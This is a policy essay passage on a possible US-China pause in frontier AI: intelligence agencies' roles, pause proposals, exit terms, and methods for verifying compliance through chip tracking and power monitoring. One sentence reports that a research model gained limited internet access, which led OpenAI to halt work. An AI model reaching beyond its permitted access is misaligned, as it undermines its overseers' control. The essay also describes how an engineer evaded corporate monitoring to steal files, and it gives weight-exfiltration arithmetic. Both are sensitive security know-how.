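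The NSA may be doing more than either document provides for. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He names no models or officials, so this remains a reported claim, but it is plausible because the Commerce Department openly restricted Anthropic's newest models in June.

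If VandeHei is right, the American government already has technical staff who can judge a model and companies that do as those staff ask, which is part of what it would need for a domestic pause. But the NSA is judging models that developers have already trained. A company that cannot release a model can still use it to develop the next one, so a hold on releases would slow public access to AI much more than it would slow AI research.

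### Guarding the weights

Trump also told the agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The agencies could share intelligence on threats, run joint exercises in attacking AI systems, vet staff, and help secure data centres against burglars and hackers. By December the NSA was working with AI companies against foreign spying, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*.

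Model weights are easy to copy once someone gains access to them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief with a steady connection of 100 megabits a second could copy it in about 22 hours. If the data centre limited outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights to one megabit a second, copying them would take about three months, giving the defenders much longer to notice the theft. This limit would not stop an employee from walking out with the weights on a disk, which is one reason why vetting staff matters.

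Protecting weights would matter even more during a pause. A thief who copied the best American model could wipe out a lead of four to nine months in a day, and the United States could not train a better one without ending the pause. Good security would therefore make a pause less risky for the leading country. The agencies cannot protect everything, however. In November 2026 Nextgov, a news site that covers government technology, reported that someone had hacked an unclassified system belonging to the CIA and the director's office.

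### What spies and thieves have taken

The clearest criminal case so far is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Between 2022 and 2023, he took more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of them work together. He got past Google's monitoring by pasting text into a notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading them to a personal account. While he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he would seem to be at work.

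Ding had founded an AI company in China and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help bring the country's computing infrastructure up to the international level. Under American law, prosecutors in an economic espionage case must show that the accused intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government asked for it. The case is therefore good evidence that China's incentives for returning engineers can encourage theft, but it does little to show that Chinese spies directed Ding, who did not take a finished model.

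China's Ministry of State Security steals technology. Xu Yanjun, an officer in its Jiangsu branch, invited American aviation engineers to give paid talks at Chinese universities and then pressed them for technical details. Belgian police arrested him in 2018, and he became the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. In 2021 a jury convicted him of plotting to steal jet-engine secrets from GE Aviation. The same approach would work on AI researchers, who travel to conferences and like to talk about their work, but Xu's case does not establish that the ministry has succeeded with them.

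Other thefts are harder to attribute. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the company's technology. Executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no links to a foreign government, and outsiders learned of the break-in only a year later. Court cases probably understate the amount of theft, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about their losses and intelligence agencies may prefer to watch a thief rather than charge him. Court cases are therefore not enough to estimate with confidence how much of China's progress depends on theft.

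### The CIA's reported briefings for AI companies

American agencies also spy on Chinese developers. The June memorandum required the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI. In September the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said publicly that the agency had expanded its spying to cover Chinese companies working on AI and chips, according to Raw Story's *CIA smashes decades-old taboo by sharing top-secret intel with private companies* (2026).

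Ellis did not mention passing the results to American companies. On 8 December the Washington Post reported that the CIA was doing so and called it a "significant shift in practice" (quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies*, 2026). One current official with direct knowledge and two former officials confirmed the briefings. According to Stan's summary in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (2026), the briefings cover China's AI strategy, where its developers are advancing or struggling, and which American technologies Chinese spies are after. Officials said Congress knew about the arrangement.

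A current and a former official named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's AI company as recipients of the intelligence, but the Post could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed the material is. The CIA declined to comment, and the director's office did not respond, according to The Express Tribune's *CIA shares secret intelligence on China's AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026). The story has three sources and is probably true in outline, but the government has not confirmed it.

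Warning a company that spies are targeting it is ordinary protective work. Telling it where a competitor is struggling is more contentious, because American presidents have long said that their spies do not steal secrets to help particular businesses. President Obama's 2014 directive and President Biden's 2022 order both rule out gathering foreign companies' secrets to give American firms a competitive edge. Both apply to signals intelligence, so the CIA might argue that they do not cover what human agents tell it, or what it collected for another purpose. The CIA would not tell the Post how the briefings fit with Biden's order. David Cohen, a former deputy director of the agency, argued in October for ending the ban on economic espionage. Supporters of this view say that Chinese spies have for years handed stolen technology to Chinese companies.

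The next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China was "gravely concerned" and accused American agencies of stealing trade secrets and of treating competition as a security issue. She was answering a journalist's question about the report, so her reaction is not evidence that the report is accurate.

The briefings could calm the race or intensify it. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a competitor that learns it is well ahead usually takes more care. An American company that heard from the CIA that its Chinese rivals were short of chips might feel able to spend longer on safety. But the officials said the purpose was to help American companies keep their lead, and an agency with that aim has little reason to emphasise a rival's weakness. The report will also make a joint pause harder to negotiate, because Chinese officials now have a reason to suspect that anything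 an American inspector saw in their data centres would reach OpenAI or Google.

### An intelligence chief in charge of AI policy

On 4 October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Clayton had led the intelligence agencies only since the summer. Combs's *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force* (2026) notes that he previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets.

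VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden part in AI safety "almost certainly" influenced the choice. This is his inference, but a sensible one. He argues that the NSA, which Clayton oversees, is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models for dangerous abilities. Clayton is also one of the few officials who can see both secret test results and secret reports on China.

The appointment gives one official conflicting duties. Clayton's agencies want the strongest models as soon as possible, and his task force may have to advise on whether developers should slow down. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics complained for years that it put promotion first, and Congress split the commission in 1974. Clayton's background as a regulator may help, but if he recommended a slowdown, he would still be advising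 the president to delay something his own staff had asked for.

### The reported request to stop code-breaking research

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but recovering them from their product would take far too long with publicly known methods. Someone who found a fast method could read messages encrypted this way, including old ones that spies had intercepted and stored.

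On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of this encryption. They said the discoveries posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The White House circulated the statement along with one from Clayton praising cooperation between the companies and the government. The NSA had already issued a public warning and told organisations how to move to the newer standards.

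VandeHei reported the next day that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI privately since the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. He wrote that the Trump administration then asked them to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied.

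According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA replied that it was not slowing AI. DiMolfetta noted the same day that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. It could have made such a request and still truthfully denied that it was slowing AI as a whole. The companies' discoveries are confirmed, but only anonymous sources support the claim that the NSA made the request, and the NSA did not deny it in its reply.

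If the request was real, it is an unusual example of a security service wanting less AI research. Officials apparently feared that American progress would help China, because Chinese spies could steal a method that nobody in China had found. The usual argument for racing is the reverse, that American restraint lets China get ahead. The officials' reasoning applies to any dangerous capability that is hard to invent but easy to copy, and it would justify some American restraint even without an agreement from China.

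But the NSA had its own motives, since it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. If companies published a method of attack, foreign governments would change their encryption and the agency would lose sources. If the companies halted their work, the agency's own mathematicians could still continue. The request also covered one narrow field, where only a few teams had to stop and the harm was easy to describe. A general pause would require the agencies to give up much more because of a danger that many officials still doubt.

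### Threat reports and trust in a rival

Intelligence agencies have reasons to make a rival look strong. They face inquiries and dismissals if they miss a real threat, but usually get a larger budget if they overstate one. In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and air force intelligence forecast that it would have hundreds within a few years. By September 1961, after new satellites had photographed much of the country, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers. By then, fear of a "missile gap" had helped John F. Kennedy win an election and strengthened support for a large American build-up.

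Intelligence agencies have a further stake in their assessments of foreign AI because they want to use AI themselves. A report that China is about to catch up supports the case for more chips and against a pause, and the public cannot check such a report. Outside estimates such as Epoch's are a partial safeguard, but they cover only models that companies have released.

But intelligence also disproved the missile gap. A president deciding whether to trust a Chinese promise to stop would need to know what Chinese developers were doing with their unreleased models and hidden compute, and the CIA's spying on those companies may be the only independent source. If the agencies found that China was keeping to an agreement, they would be credible because they had so little to gain from that finding. Compliance might be harder to establish than the number of missiles, because a launcher is visible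 in a photograph, while a data centre training a forbidden model can look the same from above as one serving customers.

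## What a pause agreement would forbid and when it would end

Both sides have to agree on what counts as a violation before either can check whether the other has paused. Nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be before it is trained. The main proposals therefore limit something easier to observe, such as the size of a training run or a test score, but each still leaves developers some way to make their models more capable.

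The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from November 2025 by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It gives the text of each article and the reasons for it. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit group of forecasters, is a scenario that recommends a slowdown called Plan A. Two shorter proposals followed on 30 November 2026, one from Amodei and one from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

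| Proposal | What it limits | Who must join | How long it lasts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training runs, large groups of chips and AI research | The United States and China, then all other countries | No fixed term, potentially decades | The United States and China both agree to lift it |
| Plan A | Compute for frontier development | The United States and China | In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 | Gradually, as both gain confidence in their systems' safety |
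| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a much stronger model to build the next one | Companies at or near the frontier, under American law | 60 to 90 days for each such model | Automatically |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | How far AI exceeds human ability | Frontier developers | No fixed term | Each limit rises once developers prove their safeguards |

### MIRI's draft treaty

The treaty would give most power to the United States and China. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of its technical staff. Other countries would have a reason to join because members could not normally sell AI chips to outsiders. Scher and colleagues want every country to take part. They estimate that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries halted, someone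 else would catch up in perhaps two years.

The central rule would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before the run started. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

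A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them have open weights. A treaty could not take back weights that are already public, but it could stop people from improving those models much.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is about 40% of the rated speed of an Nvidia H100. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so they would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A company with 100,000 such chips would reach it in about seven hours.

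The limit is far below the compute used to train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 66 times as much as the limit allows, and DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would also have been illegal. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because they expected methods to improve before any treaty took effect. They compare their proposal to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap warships they had already built, but their treaty would let people keep using existing models.

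### Why a fixed limit loosens

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP one year into a treaty would achieve as much as a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Four years in, it would match a run of 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, which is more than Epoch's estimate for GPT-5.

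The same arithmetic applies to small groups of chips. Sixteen H100s, running efficiently, would need two years to do 10²⁴ operations. If training efficiency tripled every year, after five years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about three days. The treaty's technical staff could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, eventually including those owned by ordinary people.

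Progress might be slower during a halt, because researchers often need large experiments to find out which ideas work. It might also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which equals roughly two years of ordinary progress, all at once. Governments would get little warning of another such discovery if a treaty limited only FLOP.

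### Registering chips and restricting research

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and each country would update it every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. Companies could still own their data centres and run existing models in them.

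New chips would go onto the register as they left the factory. The Executive Council could also limit how many chips the world made each year, so that no country could build up a stockpile, leave the treaty and train a forbidden model quickly.

The research rules are the most intrusive part. They cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Officials would decide which of this research to allow under supervision and which to ban. A country would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing the banned research.

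Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep a limit on compute from losing its effect over time. They point to a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone discovered it, even in a private laboratory. That precedent is weaker than it seems, because the US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the law is compatible with free speech, and because AI methods are much more widely known than bomb designs were in 1946. The best reason to think the treaty could work may be that so few people do the research that matters. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, most of whom would presumably obey the law.

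Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general. The technical staff could also exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the training limits, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the United States or China objected. These exemptions would preserve some of AI's benefits, but they would give companies a reason to describe general research as medical research.

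### What its authors concede

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt financial markets and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. A government could also abuse its powers to track researchers and control computing. They consider this less dangerous than letting a handful of people control a superintelligence. They describe their numbers as guesses and acknowledge that there is no political will for such a treaty. They also concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a different kind of AI undetected.

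Of the limitations the draft admits, its treatment of automated research has held up least well. The draft controls the training of new models much more tightly than the use of old ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use models, which would be more invasive.

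METR's November 2026 finding that AI probably causes most of the acceleration at Anthropic suggests that this point has arrived. A ban on algorithm research would be hard to enforce if a company could use thousands of copies of a permitted model to do that research inside a registered data centre. A treaty signed now would need rules about which tasks a model may do, and the draft contains only the beginnings of such rules.

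### Plan A

Plan A aims for a slowdown in which AI keeps improving. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers behind it think people can only delay superintelligence until the world is ready, not prevent it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". AI still advances enough in the scenario that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

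According to *Executive summary*, a blogger's outline of the plan, the two countries first declare their compute and pause training runs, then resume under "total research transparency". Kokotajlo, in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), wants limits on developers' compute budgets and thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. The United States could then start without waiting for a treaty, but China could race while the leader holds back, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

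Plan A's approach to algorithms is almost the opposite of MIRI's, in that it does not try to keep them secret. It tries to make larger training runs the main source of progress, because officials can count chips and see a large run coming. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* argues for openness in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". If developers could all see each other's experiments, a dangerous result in one laboratory would warn all of them.

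But openness would also give every country outside the deal the best available methods. American companies would lose the trade secrets behind part of their lead, and a country that later quit the agreement would keep everything it had learned. The plan therefore depends even more than MIRI's on knowing where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that auditing would let Washington be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in monitored sites. If China has the equivalent of two million H100s, as many as 30,000 could still be outside those sites. At the speed assumed above, they could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under a day.

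### A wait before each model helps build the next

Amodei's proposal is aimed directly at automated research. He wants American law to include five principles for companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. The fourth is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work.

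The effect of a waiting period before a company can use a new model depends on how often stronger models arrive. Suppose a company trains a much stronger model every six months and would otherwise start using it immediately. A 14-day wait would make each model unavailable for about 8% of the time before the next one arrives, a 60-day wait for about a third, and a 90-day wait for about half. If AI sped up research until a new model arrived every three months, a 90-day wait would leave each model almost no time to work on the next.

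A fixed wait restrains a company more as its research speeds up, whereas a fixed FLOP limit restrains it less. The wait also has the advantage of requiring no agreement about how much compute is dangerous. But the company could keep using its previous model during the wait. It could also improve its models in many small steps, none large enough to count as "significantly more capable". Someone would also have to monitor how the company used its models internally, which is probably why the proposal includes outside evaluators inside each company.

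The fifth principle goes further: it would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of any model whose safety had not kept pace. This could halt a company's frontier work until its safety research caught up, although Amodei rejects pauses in general. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

His plan does not require China to join. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Mowshowitz agrees. With a lead of four to nine months, that seems right for a single wait, particularly as most of the company's work would continue. It is less clear for a safety threshold that nobody knows how to meet, because the halt could outlast the lead.

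### A limit on capability, and how to measure it

Altman and Brockman would limit how far AI may surpass people. They want developers to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They want a limit even on AI that does what people want, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, 2026). The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

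Such a limit needs a measure. Pachocki had suggested perplexity eight days earlier, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pre-training. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training and tracks their loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour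 had reached a concrete milestone.

One clear advantage of limiting perplexity rather than FLOP is that the limit does not loosen in the same way as algorithms improve, because an algorithm that gets more out of the same compute also lowers perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with his own company's figures and two objections. The first was that each company measures loss on its own code, so the numbers are not comparable. An independent evaluator could probably solve much of that problem by giving every company's models the same secret test. The second objection, which is harder to answer, was that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.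 The difference came from later training, which perplexity does not capture.

Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, but this example is convincing. At best, the measure could be one part of an agreement that also covered post-training.

Neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside body to check the scores or a government to enforce the limit. Even the companies may struggle to agree on a limit. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had described to employees three proposals under discussion in the industry. The article predicted a "reality check" on how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to accept the same approach.

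### When an agreement would end

A rule that stops AI development is much easier to write than a rule for when it may start again. In the July 2026 study of exit conditions, Finke surveyed arms control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. None defines the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and its restrictions would end. Some have fixed terms, such as 15 years for the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms. Most let a country leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, usually with a few months' notice. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

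Older treaties did not need to define success because most of them restricted things their members were content to give up permanently. Few governments want to give up better AI permanently. A government that does not know when a halt will end cannot estimate how much it would give up, and it may fear that its rival will find reasons to prolong the halt. Finke notes that some people see the lack of an agreed ending as a barrier to any deal. Views on AI also change quickly, so governments will want a way out, and a government without one is more likely to cheat.

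MIRI's draft agreement suggests that the halt might end after alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, have succeeded for years and experts agree that their methods work. But the United States and China would both have to consent to lifting it, so either could refuse even if the other thought the conditions were met. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but in that time it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and neither power seems likely to do that.

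Finke compares possible conditions for ending a pause by how accurately they track the danger, how easily both sides can check them, how much freedom they leave each country, and whether earlier treaties have used them. These aims conflict. For example, a fixed end date is easy to check, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safer. Companies could also spend the last year of a fixed term preparing to expand as soon as it ended.

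Ending the pause when AI systems pass a safety test would track the danger better, but the test might be wrong. Finke describes an AI system that people had spent about 3,000 hours trying to trick into giving harmful answers. None of them succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. An agreement set to end on the first result would have ended too soon. An agreement could instead end after a period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause an accident.

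Finke recommends postponing the problem. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end.

Members could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. Finke would drop the exit clause if no such country existed.

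These terms would be easier to sign than MIRI's, but also weaker, because they end unless the members agree to continue. A country that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and wait for the limits to expire. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members might be allowed to decide, but any such group would surely include both the United States and China. An agreement must let either country prolong the limits or let either country end them, and governments that distrust each other will probably accept only the second arrangement.

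### What companies can settle alone

OpenAI has twice halted some of its work. On 18 August 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

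These pauses show that a frontier company can stop its most important work at short notice and restart it. In November OpenAI added that a central system could now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Some of the controls a government would need to impose a pause therefore already exist. But OpenAI itself chose what to stop and judged when the problem was fixed. The September pause lasted 11 days, which is too short to show whether a company would accept a year-long halt while its rivals continued.

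Anthropic has planned a longer delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. The delay is at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The company is also moving more than 100 employees to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has also stopped the general release of new frontier models.

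Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a company can delay a model by six weeks without its share price falling.

These company measures do not resolve the competition between states. No Chinese developer promised to slow down in return, and officials in Beijing have only the companies' own statements about what they stopped. Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could drop them whenever a competitor got too close. A government deciding whether to halt its own programme would want a promise from its rival that was harder to withdraw.

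## How compliance could be checked

To check a pause, inspectors would have to find the other side's AI chips, learn what those chips are doing, and look for forbidden research that needs very few of them. Two surveys from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft treaty, cover most of the available methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how feasible each method is and how long it would take to prepare. It sets a demanding standard by assuming that the violator is a government willing to spend billions of dollars on breaking the agreement and concealing the violation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 ways to check limits on research. The institute wants a halt, so it has a reason to present one as checkable, but both surveys openly acknowledge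 gaps in the methods.

### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest to follow, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) add in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory, and that only three companies make the memory. Inspectors at these plants could record each chip and follow it to a registered data centre. They would learn production volumes and customers' names, which companies prefer to keep private, but would not see AI code. A cheat could try to divert chips in transit. Building a secret factory for frontier chips is not practical yet, because such factories are too large and complex.

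Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to unidentified owners in China, and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work would trace many of these and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Those are especially likely to include smuggled chips, and Epoch estimated that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch had identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

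Once a country has declared its data centres, inspectors can visit them and check a random sample of the chips. If an operator has secretly removed 1% of the chips from a large site, an inspector who checks 300 serial numbers at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Cameras and jointly guarded exits would stop the operator from moving chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart think counting could start immediately and joint monitoring of the exits could be ready within two years. Both require a government to let foreigners into some of its most valuable buildings, but the foreigners need to see only the hardware.

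Remote checks would be less intrusive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections of data centres as relatively established and invasive mainly during set-up. It also argues that governments could use export controls to test methods that a later agreement would need.

Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to their signals. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and a cheat who extracted the key could make a different machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could prevent a capable government from extracting the key, and they expect chips with better security to take at least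 two more years. A disconnected chip won't answer, so this method helps to track declared chips but doesn't find hidden ones.

### Finding data centres that nobody declared

A government can look for undeclared sites without the other side's permission by using its own satellites, interception and other intelligence, known as national technical means. Satellites are good at finding large data centres because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images but missed all four of the smaller ones. The table gives their description of each size of data centre and the time its chips would need to repeat GPT-5's training run, based on Epoch's estimate of the run's compute and the earlier assumption of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip.

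| H100s or equivalent | Power | What an observer could see from outside | Time to repeat GPT-5's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 52 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 5 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment for the building | 6 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large industrial site | 19 days |

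The smallest sites are nearly impossible to detect, but they are also too slow to train a frontier model alone. Sites become dangerous at around 10,000 chips, and satellites can still detect them at that size unless someone hides them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, with active concealment, nobody can rule out secret sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They note that the 10,000 figure relies on a single piece of public research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

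Satellite images can also help check what a country has declared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with company announcements and finds inconsistencies at both. But in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who is using it. It also warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute.

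*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) shows that electricity records can reveal much smaller sites on the American grid. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that the draft treaty would leave unregistered, draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, about as much as 20 American homes use. The chips also run day and night, so their power use stays close to its peak, while a typical business averages about half its peak. In one sample of larger commercial buildings, fewer than 1% used power this steadily, and inspectors could visit those few.

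A cheat could hide the chips behind the electricity meter of a bigger business. Parshall assumes that the host would have to use at least five times as much power as the chips, because otherwise the increase would be noticeable. Inspectors would then have to visit a sample of possible hosts. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the number of visits is similar to the roughly 30,000 inspections that the American workplace safety agency makes each year.

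This kind of search has a precedent in British Columbia, where illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing about as much power as 16 H100s. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the thefts by more than 80%.

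Parshall also considers a secret training run of 10²⁷ FLOP that takes two years. Two years is roughly the longest run worth attempting under a treaty, because a run started later with better chips and methods would finish before a longer one. The two-year run would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and only around 50 American industrial sites use enough power to hide it. The chip count is a low estimate. At the chip speed assumed in the table, the run would need about 40,000 chips and twice the power, so even fewer sites could hide it.

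These results are encouraging for a government trying to catch private violators on its own territory. They are much less useful for checking another government's compliance, because that government may control the utilities and could falsify their records. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power without a grid connection, which a state could build more easily than a company.

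The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before an agreement. The estimate appears in a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*. With today's 20.2 million chips, that would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. The project expects the world to have far more chips by the time of an agreement, so its middle estimate is 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for any later detection. The project says that its team disagreed about this part of the analysis and remains very uncertain.

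No source gives a reliable figure for how long a site of a given size could stay secret. Parshall aims to find such a site within two years. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from its hidden chips, but this doesn't estimate how soon anyone would find the secret project.

### Learning what the chips are doing

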